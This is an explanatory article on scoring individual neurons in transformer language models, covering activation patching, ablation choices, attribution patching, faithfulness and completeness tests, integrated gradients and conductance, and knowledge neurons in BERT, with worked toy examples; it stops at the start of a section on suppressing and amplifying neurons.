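# Scoring the importance of individual neurons in transformer models: faithfulness and completeness

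## Neurons, importance scores and the tests of a circuit

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Anyone with the model's weights can record each number it computes along the way, but those numbers come without labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out which of them produce a given output, and how. The smallest unit in much of this work is the neuron, a single number inside one of the model's layers. Going by the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers.

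A scoring method gives each neuron a number for its contribution to one output, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is" after "The parents". Different methods rank the same neurons differently, and there is no known correct ranking for a trained model to compare them with. Researchers therefore check a ranking by overwriting some neurons, running the model again and measuring how the output changes. They test the top-ranked neurons for faithfulness and completeness, and a selection can pass either test and fail the other. The selection is faithful if it can reproduce the behaviour without the remaining neurons, and complete if the behaviour disappears when the selected neurons are overwritten.

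### Where a neuron sits

The model first turns each token into a vector, 4,096 numbers long in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. That vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither layer replaces the vector. Each computes a new one of the same length and adds it on, so that after block i the vector at a given token position is

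r(i) = r(i−1) + attention output(i) + MLP output(i).

This running sum is the residual stream. Attention layers, which consist of several parallel units called heads, move information between token positions. MLPs work on each position separately. After the last block, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

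A plain MLP has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

h = ReLU(W_in x), MLP(x) = W_out h.

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero and leaves the others alone. Each coordinate of h is one neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. Many recent models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated version instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several such designs, and the one called SwiGLU has three matrices:

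h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), MLP(x) = W_down h.

SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a smooth variant of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A neuron is still one coordinate of h, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection W_down, but it is now a product of two quantities and can easily be positive or negative.

The last multiplication, W_down h, is a sum with one term per neuron, and each term is the neuron's activation times a fixed column of W_down. A neuron therefore moves the residual stream along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Overwriting the neuron's activation changes that amount and nothing else in the layer.

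The coordinates of the MLP output are different from neurons. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 4,096 of these coordinates per layer, and each one mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives a neuron's axis a special status that an axis of the MLP output lacks. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for any coordinate axis of a model's internal vectors, with or without a nonlinearity before it, so neuron counts may not be comparable across papers. Counts can also depend on token position, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the same neuron at two positions as two separate units.

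### The metric and the counterfactual input

An importance score is defined relative to a metric m, a single number that researchers compute from the model's output. The usual choice is the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong next token. After "The parents", m would be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The softmax denominator cancels, so m is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. At m = 4.0 the model gives "are" about 55 times the probability of "is", and at m = 0.5 less than twice the probability. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the logit difference in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, based on earlier comparisons, but they acknowledge that no metric is perfect and that the metric partly defines the task.

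The definition also requires a counterfactual input, a second prompt that matches the original except for a change that flips the right answer. For example, "The parent" is a counterfactual for "The parents". The choice of counterfactual affects which parts of the model the comparison isolates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Comparing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" isolates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Comparing it with the same sentence in Italian isolates the parts that track the language of the text, and may miss the parts that recall facts.

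### Patching and ablation

Activation patching uses the two prompts together. The experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual input x′ and saves its activations, then runs it on the original input x while overwriting one neuron v with the saved value. All later layers recompute from there. The effect of the patch is

effect(v) = m(x, with v set to v(x′)) − m(x).

A large drop means that the neuron carried information which distinguishes the two prompts and on which the right answer depended.

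Patching is one of a family of interventions called ablations, which overwrite activations to remove what they contribute. Ablations differ in the replacement value they use. Zero ablation uses 0, which is simple but somewhat arbitrary. If a neuron's activation is near 3 on every input, later layers may depend on that 3 as a constant offset, and zeroing removes the offset along with any signal. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over a dataset, which keeps whatever is constant across that dataset and removes what varies. Counterfactual ablation, also known as resample ablation, uses the neuron's value on the counterfactual input, as activation patching does. Mueller and colleagues note an argument for it, which is that components only take values they would actually take on some input.

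These choices change results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. When they varied the procedure on published circuits, the scores changed substantially, and they concluded that such a score reflects the experimenter's method as well as the circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test that keeps 67 attention heads and the late MLPs and overwrites every other head's output at one token position. When the replacement values were averages over natural text, the model's margin for the right answer fell from +1.13 nats (units of natural logarithm) to −0.79. Taken at face value, this result means the circuit did nothing useful, but the drop may be due as much to the averages as to the choice of heads.

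### One gradient for all neurons

Exact patching takes a lot of compute because it requires a separate forward pass for each neuron at each token position. For one pair of ten-token prompts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, that is about 4.6 million passes. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model.

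The standard way round this is a first-order approximation. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can deliver the derivative of m with respect to every activation in one backward pass. Multiplying each derivative by the change that a patch would make gives

effect(v) ≈ (v(x′) − v(x)) × ∂m/∂v,

with the derivative taken on the original input. Say a neuron has activation 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the derivative is 0.4. The estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6, a fall of 0.6 in the logit difference. (Some papers subtract in the other order, so that a positive score marks a neuron that supports the right answer.) The method, attribution patching, costs two forward passes and one backward pass however many neurons there are. It would be exact if m depended on each activation along a straight line. Real models curve, and several other methods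 try to allow for that, among them integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the derivative along a path between two inputs.

### Faithfulness and completeness

When someone ranks neurons by importance score, keeps the top k and says that these produce the behaviour, they are making a claim about the model. The selected set is a circuit, whether or not it also lists the connections between its neurons. Accurate scores are not enough to show that the claim is true. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) aims to make the individual estimates more accurate, but acknowledges that low error on isolated effects does not imply a faithful circuit. The effect of intervening on several neurons together may differ from the sum of their individual effects, so a test of the circuit has to intervene on many neurons at once.

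The two tests in general use go back to Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and the ratio form below to Marks and colleagues. Write m(M) for the average metric of the intact model, m(C) for its value when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit C, and m(∅) for its value with everything ablated, inside and outside. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

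Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit's complement in place of C. The experimenter now ablates the circuit itself and leaves the rest running:

completeness = (m(complement) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The name is unfortunate, since a low completeness score is the good one.

Suppose a model has m(M) = 4.0 and m(∅) = 0.5. A circuit reaches m(C) = 3.8 by itself, and the rest of the model reaches 0.7 without it. Faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.5 = 0.94 and completeness is 0.2 / 3.5 = 0.06. The circuit recovers nearly all of the behaviour that ablation can destroy, and the rest of the model recovers little of it. Subtracting m(∅) matters mostly for completeness. Without the subtraction, faithfulness would barely change, from 0.94 to 0.95, but completeness would roughly triple to 0.175, because it would include the preference for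 the right answer that remains even when everything is ablated.

"Everything" in these definitions means every component in scope, that is, every component the test may ablate. If only MLP neurons are in scope, the attention layers run as normal throughout. m(∅) then includes whatever performance they achieve without informative neurons, and a faithfulness of 0.94 means that the circuit recovers 94% of what the neurons add to that performance. m(∅) also depends on the kind of ablation. Mean ablation tends to leave the two answers about equally likely. Counterfactual ablation of a wide enough scope makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, so m(∅) is negative and the denominator grows.

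Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Because m is an average, errors can also cancel. For example, a circuit that gives 2 on half the prompts and 6 on the other half has a perfect score against a model that gives 4 on all of them. The whole model, taken as a circuit, is trivially faithful and complete, so the scores mean little without the circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at a series of sizes, from 0.1% of the components up to all of them, and compare methods by the area under the curve.

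### Two neurons that do the same job

A circuit can reproduce the whole behaviour and still omit neurons that matter, because neurons can be redundant. For example, a model could have two neurons, a and b, with output max(a, b), and receive an input on which a = b = 1. The metric is the output, and ablation sets a neuron to 0.

If the output is max(a, b) and both neurons have the value 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. A method that scores neurons by single ablations would therefore give both a score of zero and discard them. Suppose the proposed circuit is {a}. Ablating b leaves the output at 1, so faithfulness is 1. Ablating a while b still runs also leaves the output at 1, so the completeness score is 1, the worst value. The circuit reproduces the behaviour but omits half of the mechanism, so deleting neuron a would not remove the behaviour.

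The opposite failure occurs with min(a, b), where the output needs both neurons. The circuit {a} has a completeness score of 0, the ideal, because removing a destroys the behaviour. But its faithfulness is also 0, because a cannot produce the behaviour alone.

| Output | Circuit | Faithfulness (best: 1) | Completeness (best: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | {a} | 1 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | {a} | 0 | 0 |
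| a + b | {a} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| any of these | {a, b} | 1 | 0 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generalises the pattern by describing circuits as combinations of OR gates (like max), AND gates (like min) and adders. The smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete circuit both need every input to each adder. The faithful circuit also needs every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, while the complete circuit needs the reverse. Searching for a small faithful circuit therefore favours dropping redundant neurons.

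Running the experiment in reverse helps detect redundant neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring clean activations one at a time. If the output is max(a, b) and both neurons start at 0, restoring either one returns the output to 1, so both neurons show an effect. This doesn't work for min(a, b), because the output stays at 0 until both neurons are restored. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two directions.

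Single ablations cover only the states (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the output is 1 at all three. A model whose output was always 1, whatever the two neurons did, would produce identical data. Only the state (0, 0) distinguishes that model from max(a, b), and reaching it requires a joint ablation. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) quantifies this problem for patching of connected components. For idealised linear connections and hypotheses in the form of cubic polynomials, patching one component at a time gives no information about 30.0% of the dimensions of the hypothesis space with two components and 71.4% with five. The practical effect varies. On one connection between attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so single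 measurements were fairly reliable there.

### The original, stricter test

Wang and colleagues studied attention heads, and their completeness criterion was stricter than the ratio. Their task was indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 heads and measured faithfulness as a plain difference, |m(M) − m(C)|. The intact model had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, or 87% of the model's performance. Their tests of the circuit left every MLP running as normal, so this figure does not apply to neurons. The MLPs do matter to the task, because the model could not perform it in a separate trial that knocked out all of them after the first layer.

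When they knocked out the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They therefore added a second criterion, that the circuit and the model should behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference between m(C without K) and m(M without K) should be small. In the max example, the circuit {a} fails this test when K = {a}, since the circuit without a gives 0 and the model without a gives 1. For their own circuit, the best-known in the field, the difference stayed small when they chose K at random or by type of head. But a greedy search, their strictest test, showed that the circuit is incomplete, finding subsets for which the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

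The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so nobody can check them all. Chen and colleagues say that small samples are unreliable, so they use a simpler test, the completeness ratio, which removes the whole circuit at once (the single case K = C). This test can miss things that the original would catch. Suppose the output is max(a, b) × c, all three neurons are at 1, and the proposed circuit is {a, c}. The circuit alone gives 1, so faithfulness is 1. Removing the circuit sets c to 0, so the output and completeness are both 0. Both scores are perfect, even though the circuit omits b, a full substitute for a. Testing the subset K = {a} reveals the omission, because the model without a gives 1 and the circuit without a gives 0. A good completeness score thus rules out a backup that works with the whole circuit gone, but not one that shares some parts with the circuit.

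Wang and colleagues used a third criterion, minimality, which requires each member of the circuit to make a real difference once some set of other members is removed. Most neuron studies use the circuit's size instead.

### Conservation, the other "completeness"

The attribution literature had already given the word another meaning. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, call a method complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the actual input and on a baseline input, such as a black image:

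sum of scores = F(x) − F(x′).

The usage is still current, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists completeness among its axioms. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" in one paper for both the ablation ratio and the fact that their scores keep the same total from layer to layer. Conservation is a better name for the sum property. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) use that term in *RelP* for the relevance scores that their method passes backward through a network.

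Conservation and circuit completeness do not imply each other. Conservation is a property of a list of scores and is checked by adding them, while completeness is a property of a set of neurons and requires running the damaged model. In the max example, with a baseline of a = b = 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, so any pair of scores that sums to 1 satisfies conservation. A method that scores a as 1 and b as 0 therefore satisfies it, but the circuit made of its top-ranked neuron has the worst possible completeness score. Single ablations score both neurons as 0, which violates conservation, although the two neurons together form a complete circuit.

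## Conductance: integrated gradients for hidden neurons

Integrated gradients (IG) was originally a method for scoring a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. In 2018 a group at Google extended it to hidden neurons and called the extension conductance. Circuit researchers later adopted two similar methods. The three can give the same neuron different scores, but all are meant to correct the same fault in the plain gradient.

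### Saturation

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change in a neuron's activation, while an ablation usually makes a large change. For example, if a neuron has activation h and the output is f(h) = 1 − ReLU(1 − h), the output rises with h until h = 1 and then stays at 1. At h = 2 the derivative is 0, so gradient times activation gives the neuron a score of 0, even though moving h from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation, where the output depends on the neuron but is flat around the neuron's current activation.

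Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function as their example, avoid the problem by averaging the derivative over the whole way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together along a straight line. In the example, h moves from 0 to 2, and the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average derivative is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change in h, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the whole change in the output.

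In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Conservation means the scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so if they don't, the sum needs more points.

IG's inventors justified it with axioms because they distrusted the available experiments. If deleting the top-scoring pixels lowers a network's output, the reason may be that the pixels mattered or that the network had never seen an image damaged in that way. One axiom, linearity, requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks equal the same weighted sum of their separate scores. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy linearity, conservation and two further axioms. Among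 single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

The axioms do not determine which neurons belong in a circuit. For the output min(a, b) with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, IG assigns the full score of 1 to a and 0 to b, because a is smaller than b all along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that another method would assign 1/2 to each, and consider the choice somewhat subjective. But setting b to 0 reduces the output to 0, so a circuit without b is not faithful. For max(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 0.9, IG also assigns 0 to b, and so misses a redundant neuron.

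### From inputs to neurons

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define conductance by asking how much of the inputs' IG scores flows through a given neuron. If y_1, y_2 and so on are the activations of a hidden layer, the chain rule gives

∂F/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂F/∂y_j) × (∂y_j/∂x_i).

Each term is the part of input i's influence that passes through neuron j. Putting this into the IG formula, keeping only the term for one neuron y and adding up over all the inputs gives

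Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂x_i) dα.

Computing conductance directly from its formula requires the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input at every step. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled badly, so they limited one of their main tests to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, got rid of most of the cost by using the chain rule once more. On the straight path each input changes at the constant rate x_i − x′_i. The sum over inputs of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂y/∂x_i is therefore the rate at which y itself changes, dy/dα, and

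Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα.

To compute this, one runs the network on a series of blends between baseline and input. At each blend, one multiplies the neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous blend, then sums the products across all blends. One forward and one backward pass per blend cover all the neurons at once. The new form also shows that conductance is IG applied to the hidden layer, but along the curve that the activations trace as the inputs move in a straight line.

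### The tests of 2018

Neither paper used a transformer. Dhamdhere and colleagues used Inception, an image classifier, and a small convolutional network that rates the sentiment of reviews. They scored each filter, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places, by summing its neurons' conductances. For 100 inputs to each network, they ablated filters one at a time and correlated several scores with the resulting drop in the output. One alternative to conductance was internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path but does not multiply it by any change in activation.

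| Score | Correlation, image network | Correlation, sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Conductance clearly outperformed two of the other methods but did worse than the plain gradient on both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the loss to the gradient an artefact, because ablating filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient with one large step. Their argument is fair if the goal is to divide up credit for the whole output, but less convincing if the goal is to predict the effects of ablations, which is what later circuit researchers wanted scores to do.

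Their second test removed several filters together. Ablating an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484, was enough to change the image network's prediction, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. This is a rough test of what is now called completeness, but changing the label is fairly easy because the correct class only has to score below one other class.

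The third test used the scores to pick filters for a new classifier that distinguished five kinds of image. Over four such tasks, a classifier using the top five filters by conductance was right 69% of the time, compared with 57% for gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the accuracies were closer, at 88% and 84%. These results show that the filters carry information about the class, but a new classifier can use information that the original network doesn't use.

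Shrikumar and colleagues ran a test closer to the way researchers now test circuits. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and reset them all to those values. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, conductance was off by 255.5 on average, and the plain gradient times the change in activation was off by 255.3. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from the baseline backward through the network, was off by 145.7. It was also faster, taking 15 seconds against 564 for conductance with ten steps. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the plain gradient to do this well elsewhere, because of saturation.

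The early evidence for preferring conductance to a single gradient was mixed. The theoretical case was stronger than the experimental one, and neither paper tested faithfulness.

### Two variants for circuits

Arora and colleagues describe conductance as arguably the most principled way to apply IG inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks do not use it. These benchmarks use two other formulas, which compare the original prompt x with a counterfactual prompt x′ rather than with a black image or a vector of zeros.

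Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced the variant that goes by the name IG-inputs. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts, the vectors that stand for the tokens at the model's entrance, and average the gradient over the blends:

IG-inputs(y) = (y(x) − y(x′)) × average over the path of ∂F/∂y.

This amounts to multiplying internal influence by the change in activation, which the older measure left out. Hanna and colleagues scored connections between components, so they multiplied the change in the sending component by the gradient at the receiving one. For a neuron, the change and the gradient are both measured at the neuron itself.

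Marks and colleagues leave the prompt as it is and move the activation directly from its counterfactual value to its original one. The name for this is IG-activations:

IG-activations(y) = (y(x) − y(x′)) × ∫₀¹ ∂m(x, with y set to y_α)/∂y dα,

where y_α = y(x′) + α(y(x) − y(x′)). Earlier work on facts in BERT, an older language model from Google, had scaled activations up from zero in much the same way.

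A chain with one neuron shows how the formulas differ. Let y = x² and F = y², with x going from 0 to 1, so the output F also goes from 0 to 1. The gradient ∂F/∂y is 2y.

- Conductance follows the neuron as it moves. At point α the activation is α², the gradient is 2α² and the activation changes at the rate 2α. The integral of 4α³ is 1.
- IG-inputs averages the gradient 2α² over the path, which gives 2/3, and multiplies by the total change of 1. The score is 2/3.
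- IG-activations moves y evenly from 0 to 1. The average of 2α is 1, and so is the score.

IG-inputs loses a third of the effect because it weights all the steps equally. The neuron's activation changes little at first, when its gradient is small, and most near the end, when the gradient is large. Arora and colleagues say that IG-inputs is a reasonable approximation to conductance if the activation changes at a fairly constant rate.

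Even so, conductance can be a worse guide to patching than IG-inputs. Suppose F = a × b with b = x and a = 4x(1 − x), and x again goes from 0 to 1. Neuron a is 0 at both ends, so patching it changes nothing. Its conductance, however, is −2/3, because it rises and falls while b is growing. IG-inputs multiplies by the total change in activation, so it gives the neuron a score of 0. Someone who wants to know which neurons distinguish two prompts would probably prefer the IG-inputs score.

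### What IG-inputs gained in GPT-2

Hanna and colleagues tested their variant on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections between its attention heads, MLPs, inputs and outputs. For six tasks, they used the scores to build circuits of increasing size and measured the circuits' faithfulness with counterfactual ablation. They compared their variant with attribution patching, which uses only the gradient on the original prompt, and with exact patching of each connection.

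IG-inputs matched or beat the single gradient on every task, but the margin varied widely. When the task was to name a capital's country, its faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. On subject–verb agreement, the single gradient produced completely unfaithful circuits until they reached 1,000 connections, partly because it underestimated the importance of the link from the embeddings to the first MLP. On indirect object identification, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

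Oddly, IG-inputs did not reliably estimate the exact patching effects with smaller errors than the single gradient, and the single gradient's ranking of all connections was closer to the exact one. IG-inputs was more often right about the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit. Completeness remained untested. Hanna and colleagues chose connections by the absolute value of their scores so as not to miss the harmful ones, but said that they could not prove their circuits complete.

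Hanna and colleagues used only five steps, instead of the 20 to 300 recommended for images. Five steps give a coarse estimate. In the example with y = x², the five-step sum gives 0.88, while the exact average is 0.67. Yet circuits built with three or more steps were all about equally faithful. One explanation they offer is that two matched prompts lie much closer together than a photograph and a black image. Averaging the gradients on the two prompts, with no blends, worked as well as IG-inputs on every task except subject–verb agreement. Most of the benefit may therefore come from computing the gradient at a second point rather than from following the path.

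The method also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's output probabilities before and after an intervention, a common measure of damage to the model that the single gradient cannot use. On the original prompt this divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is also 0 and every connection would get a score of 0, but on the blends the gradient is not 0. IG-inputs is still used because it handles saturation, for example in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which is about editing facts in language models.

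### One neuron or a whole layer

IG-activations has an exact meaning when one neuron moves and nothing else does. Integrating a derivative from one end to the other gives the difference between the ends, so

IG-activations(y) = m(x) − m(x, with y set to y(x′)).

This is the effect of activation patching with the sign reversed. For a single neuron, one patched run gives the same number more directly, without gradients, so IG-activations saves time only if it moves many neurons at once.

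Marks and colleagues do this for units that do not depend on each other, such as the neurons of one layer, and work through the model layer by layer. At ten steps per layer, scoring the MLP neurons of a 32-layer model takes 320 backward passes, while ten-step IG-inputs takes ten. They accepted the extra computation because their models were small and because the single gradient underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Arora and colleagues later found smaller faithful circuits for subject–verb agreement with relevance patching, which takes one backward pass.

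Moving neurons together changes what their scores measure. Suppose two neurons have activations a = b = x and the output is F = a × b, with x going from 0 to 1. Patching either neuron back to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, so each has an exact effect of 1. If only the first neuron moves, b stays at 1 and the first neuron's score is 1. If both move together, the gradient for a is b, which averages 1/2 over the path, so each neuron scores 1/2. These scores add up to the effect of patching both neurons, but each is only half the effect of patching one. This can happen even when neither neuron depends on the other, because later layers can still combine them.

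| Score | y in F = y², y = x² | a and b in F = a × b, a = b = x |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, sign reversed | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient on the original × change | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Conductance | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| IG-inputs | 2/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| IG-activations, one neuron at a time | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| IG-activations, whole layer together | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Interpolating neurons in different layers at the same time also gives earlier neurons the wrong scores, because overwriting a later neuron with an interpolated value cuts off or weakens its response to earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit-finding software of Miller and colleagues interpolates all components at once. The software's circuits were less faithful than those from IG-inputs on five of the six tasks.

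### When the scores add up

Dhamdhere and colleagues state that the conductances of any single hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). Their proof splits each input's gradient into one term per neuron, and these terms make up the whole gradient only if every path from input to output goes through one of the neurons. The layers they studied met that condition, but the MLP neurons of one transformer layer do not, because the residual stream carries information past them.

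For instance, suppose a model has two MLP layers of one neuron each. The residual stream starts at x. The first neuron adds h₁ = 2x, which makes the stream r = 3x, and the second adds h₂ = r, so the output is F = 6x. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 6. The first neuron's conductance is 4, since it adds 2 directly and another 2 through the second neuron. The second neuron's conductance is 3, so neither layer accounts for the full 6.

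Adding the layers together does not help, because 4 + 3 = 7 rather than 6. The sum counts the path through both neurons twice and leaves out the path that bypasses both. Conservation requires units that cut every path exactly once. The residual stream between two blocks does this if one includes all token positions. So do the neurons of one layer together with the part of the residual stream that bypasses them. In the example, the second neuron contributes 3 and the stream beside it contributes the other 3.

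When the scores cover only MLP neurons, their sum can therefore fall short of F(x) − F(x′) without any mistake, so the usual check on the number of steps does not work for those neurons alone. IG-activations for a whole layer allows a different check, because its scores should add up to the effect of patching that layer while the rest of the residual stream keeps its original content. IG-inputs has no such guarantee even when its units cut every path, as the score of 2/3 shows.

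### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that methods that are both conserving and linear can fail to beat random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. Both IG and SHAP, a popular method that scores inputs by averaging over many combinations of them, are conserving and linear. The theorem concerns input features, but it is also relevant to hidden neurons when a method treats a layer as the input to the rest of the network.

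Three functions of one neuron's activation h illustrate the reasoning. Each equals 0 at the baseline h = 0 and 1 at the actual value h = 2.

- 1 − ReLU(1 − h) is flat at h = 2.
- h/2 is still rising there.
- A function that climbs to 2 at h = 1 and then comes down to 1 is falling there.

All three have the same score of 1 because of conservation, so we cannot tell from the score whether a slightly higher activation would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. One can also change the score without changing this local behaviour, by reshaping a function away from h = 2 and keeping it the same nearby. The argument extends to many inputs by applying linearity to models that are sums of one-input functions.

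The argument applies when the model class is flexible enough to contain such functions, as neural networks are, and the baseline lies outside the region that the question is about. In the worst case, no rule for inferring the answer from the score is then right more often than a coin flip. This does not imply that IG misleads on most trained networks.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies the result to three common uses of scores: describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding features the model relies on by accident, and telling people what they could change to get a different decision. It recommends defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. For example, to find out whether raising a feature raises the output, one can raise the feature by several amounts and check the output each time. Bilodeau and colleagues show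 that this approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more elaborate.

The plain gradient, which failed in the saturation example, correctly shows that a small change at h = 2 has no effect. IG correctly measures the effect of moving h all the way back to 0, which is usually the relevant effect for circuits. For a single neuron, this effect depends only on the endpoints, which conservation fixes. For a group of neurons, the remedy is to use the ablation tests of faithfulness and completeness. Matryoshka attribution, a 2026 method that its developers say escapes the theorem, learns its ranking instead of computing it from a formula.

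## Knowledge neurons: locating facts in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft Research reported that they could trace a fact in BERT, such as the capital of Ireland, to about four neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Their attribution method was the first to be widely used for neurons in transformers, and it is still in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses it to find neurons related to social bias.

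### Choosing the neurons

The method builds on a proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues that an MLP works as a memory. In their account, the first matrix holds keys, which detect patterns in the input, and the second holds values, which the layer adds to the residual stream when a key matches. A neuron's activation then measures how strongly its key matches the input. If this memory stores facts, certain neurons should respond to prompts about a fact and make the model more likely to give the right answer.

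BERT fills in blanks, and it reads the text on both sides of the blank. Dai and colleagues therefore turned each fact into a cloze prompt, a sentence with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored MLP neurons only at the position of the blank. Their version, BERT-base-cased, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, which makes 36,864 candidates. The metric was P, the probability of the right answer, and the score of a neuron with activation w was

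score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα.

Here P′ is the derivative of P with respect to the neuron's activation, and α scales that activation from zero to its actual value. This is the IG-activations formula with a baseline of zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes the method as an adaptation of conductance, although the method varies the activation rather than the input.

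Such a score equals the effect of zeroing the neuron only if no other neuron is changed at the same time. Dai and colleagues must have changed many neurons at once, because twenty steps for each of 36,864 neurons on nine prompts would take 6.6 million passes, and they needed only 13.3 seconds on average for a fact with nine prompts.

For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. Some of these would reflect grammar or wording rather than the fact, so they repeated the scoring on paraphrases of the prompt and kept only the neurons shared by more than a set percentage of the paraphrases. They started this threshold at 70% and adjusted it for each relation, such as "capital of", in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The reported average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore largely results from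 this setting and is not evidence that BERT uses about four neurons for a fact.

The paraphrase filter removes neurons that respond to one particular wording. It can't remove neurons that respond whenever the answer is a city, because the answer to every paraphrase is a city. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, nearly a third of the set, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some of the neurons probably respond more to the relation than to the individual fact.

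### Suppressing and amplifying

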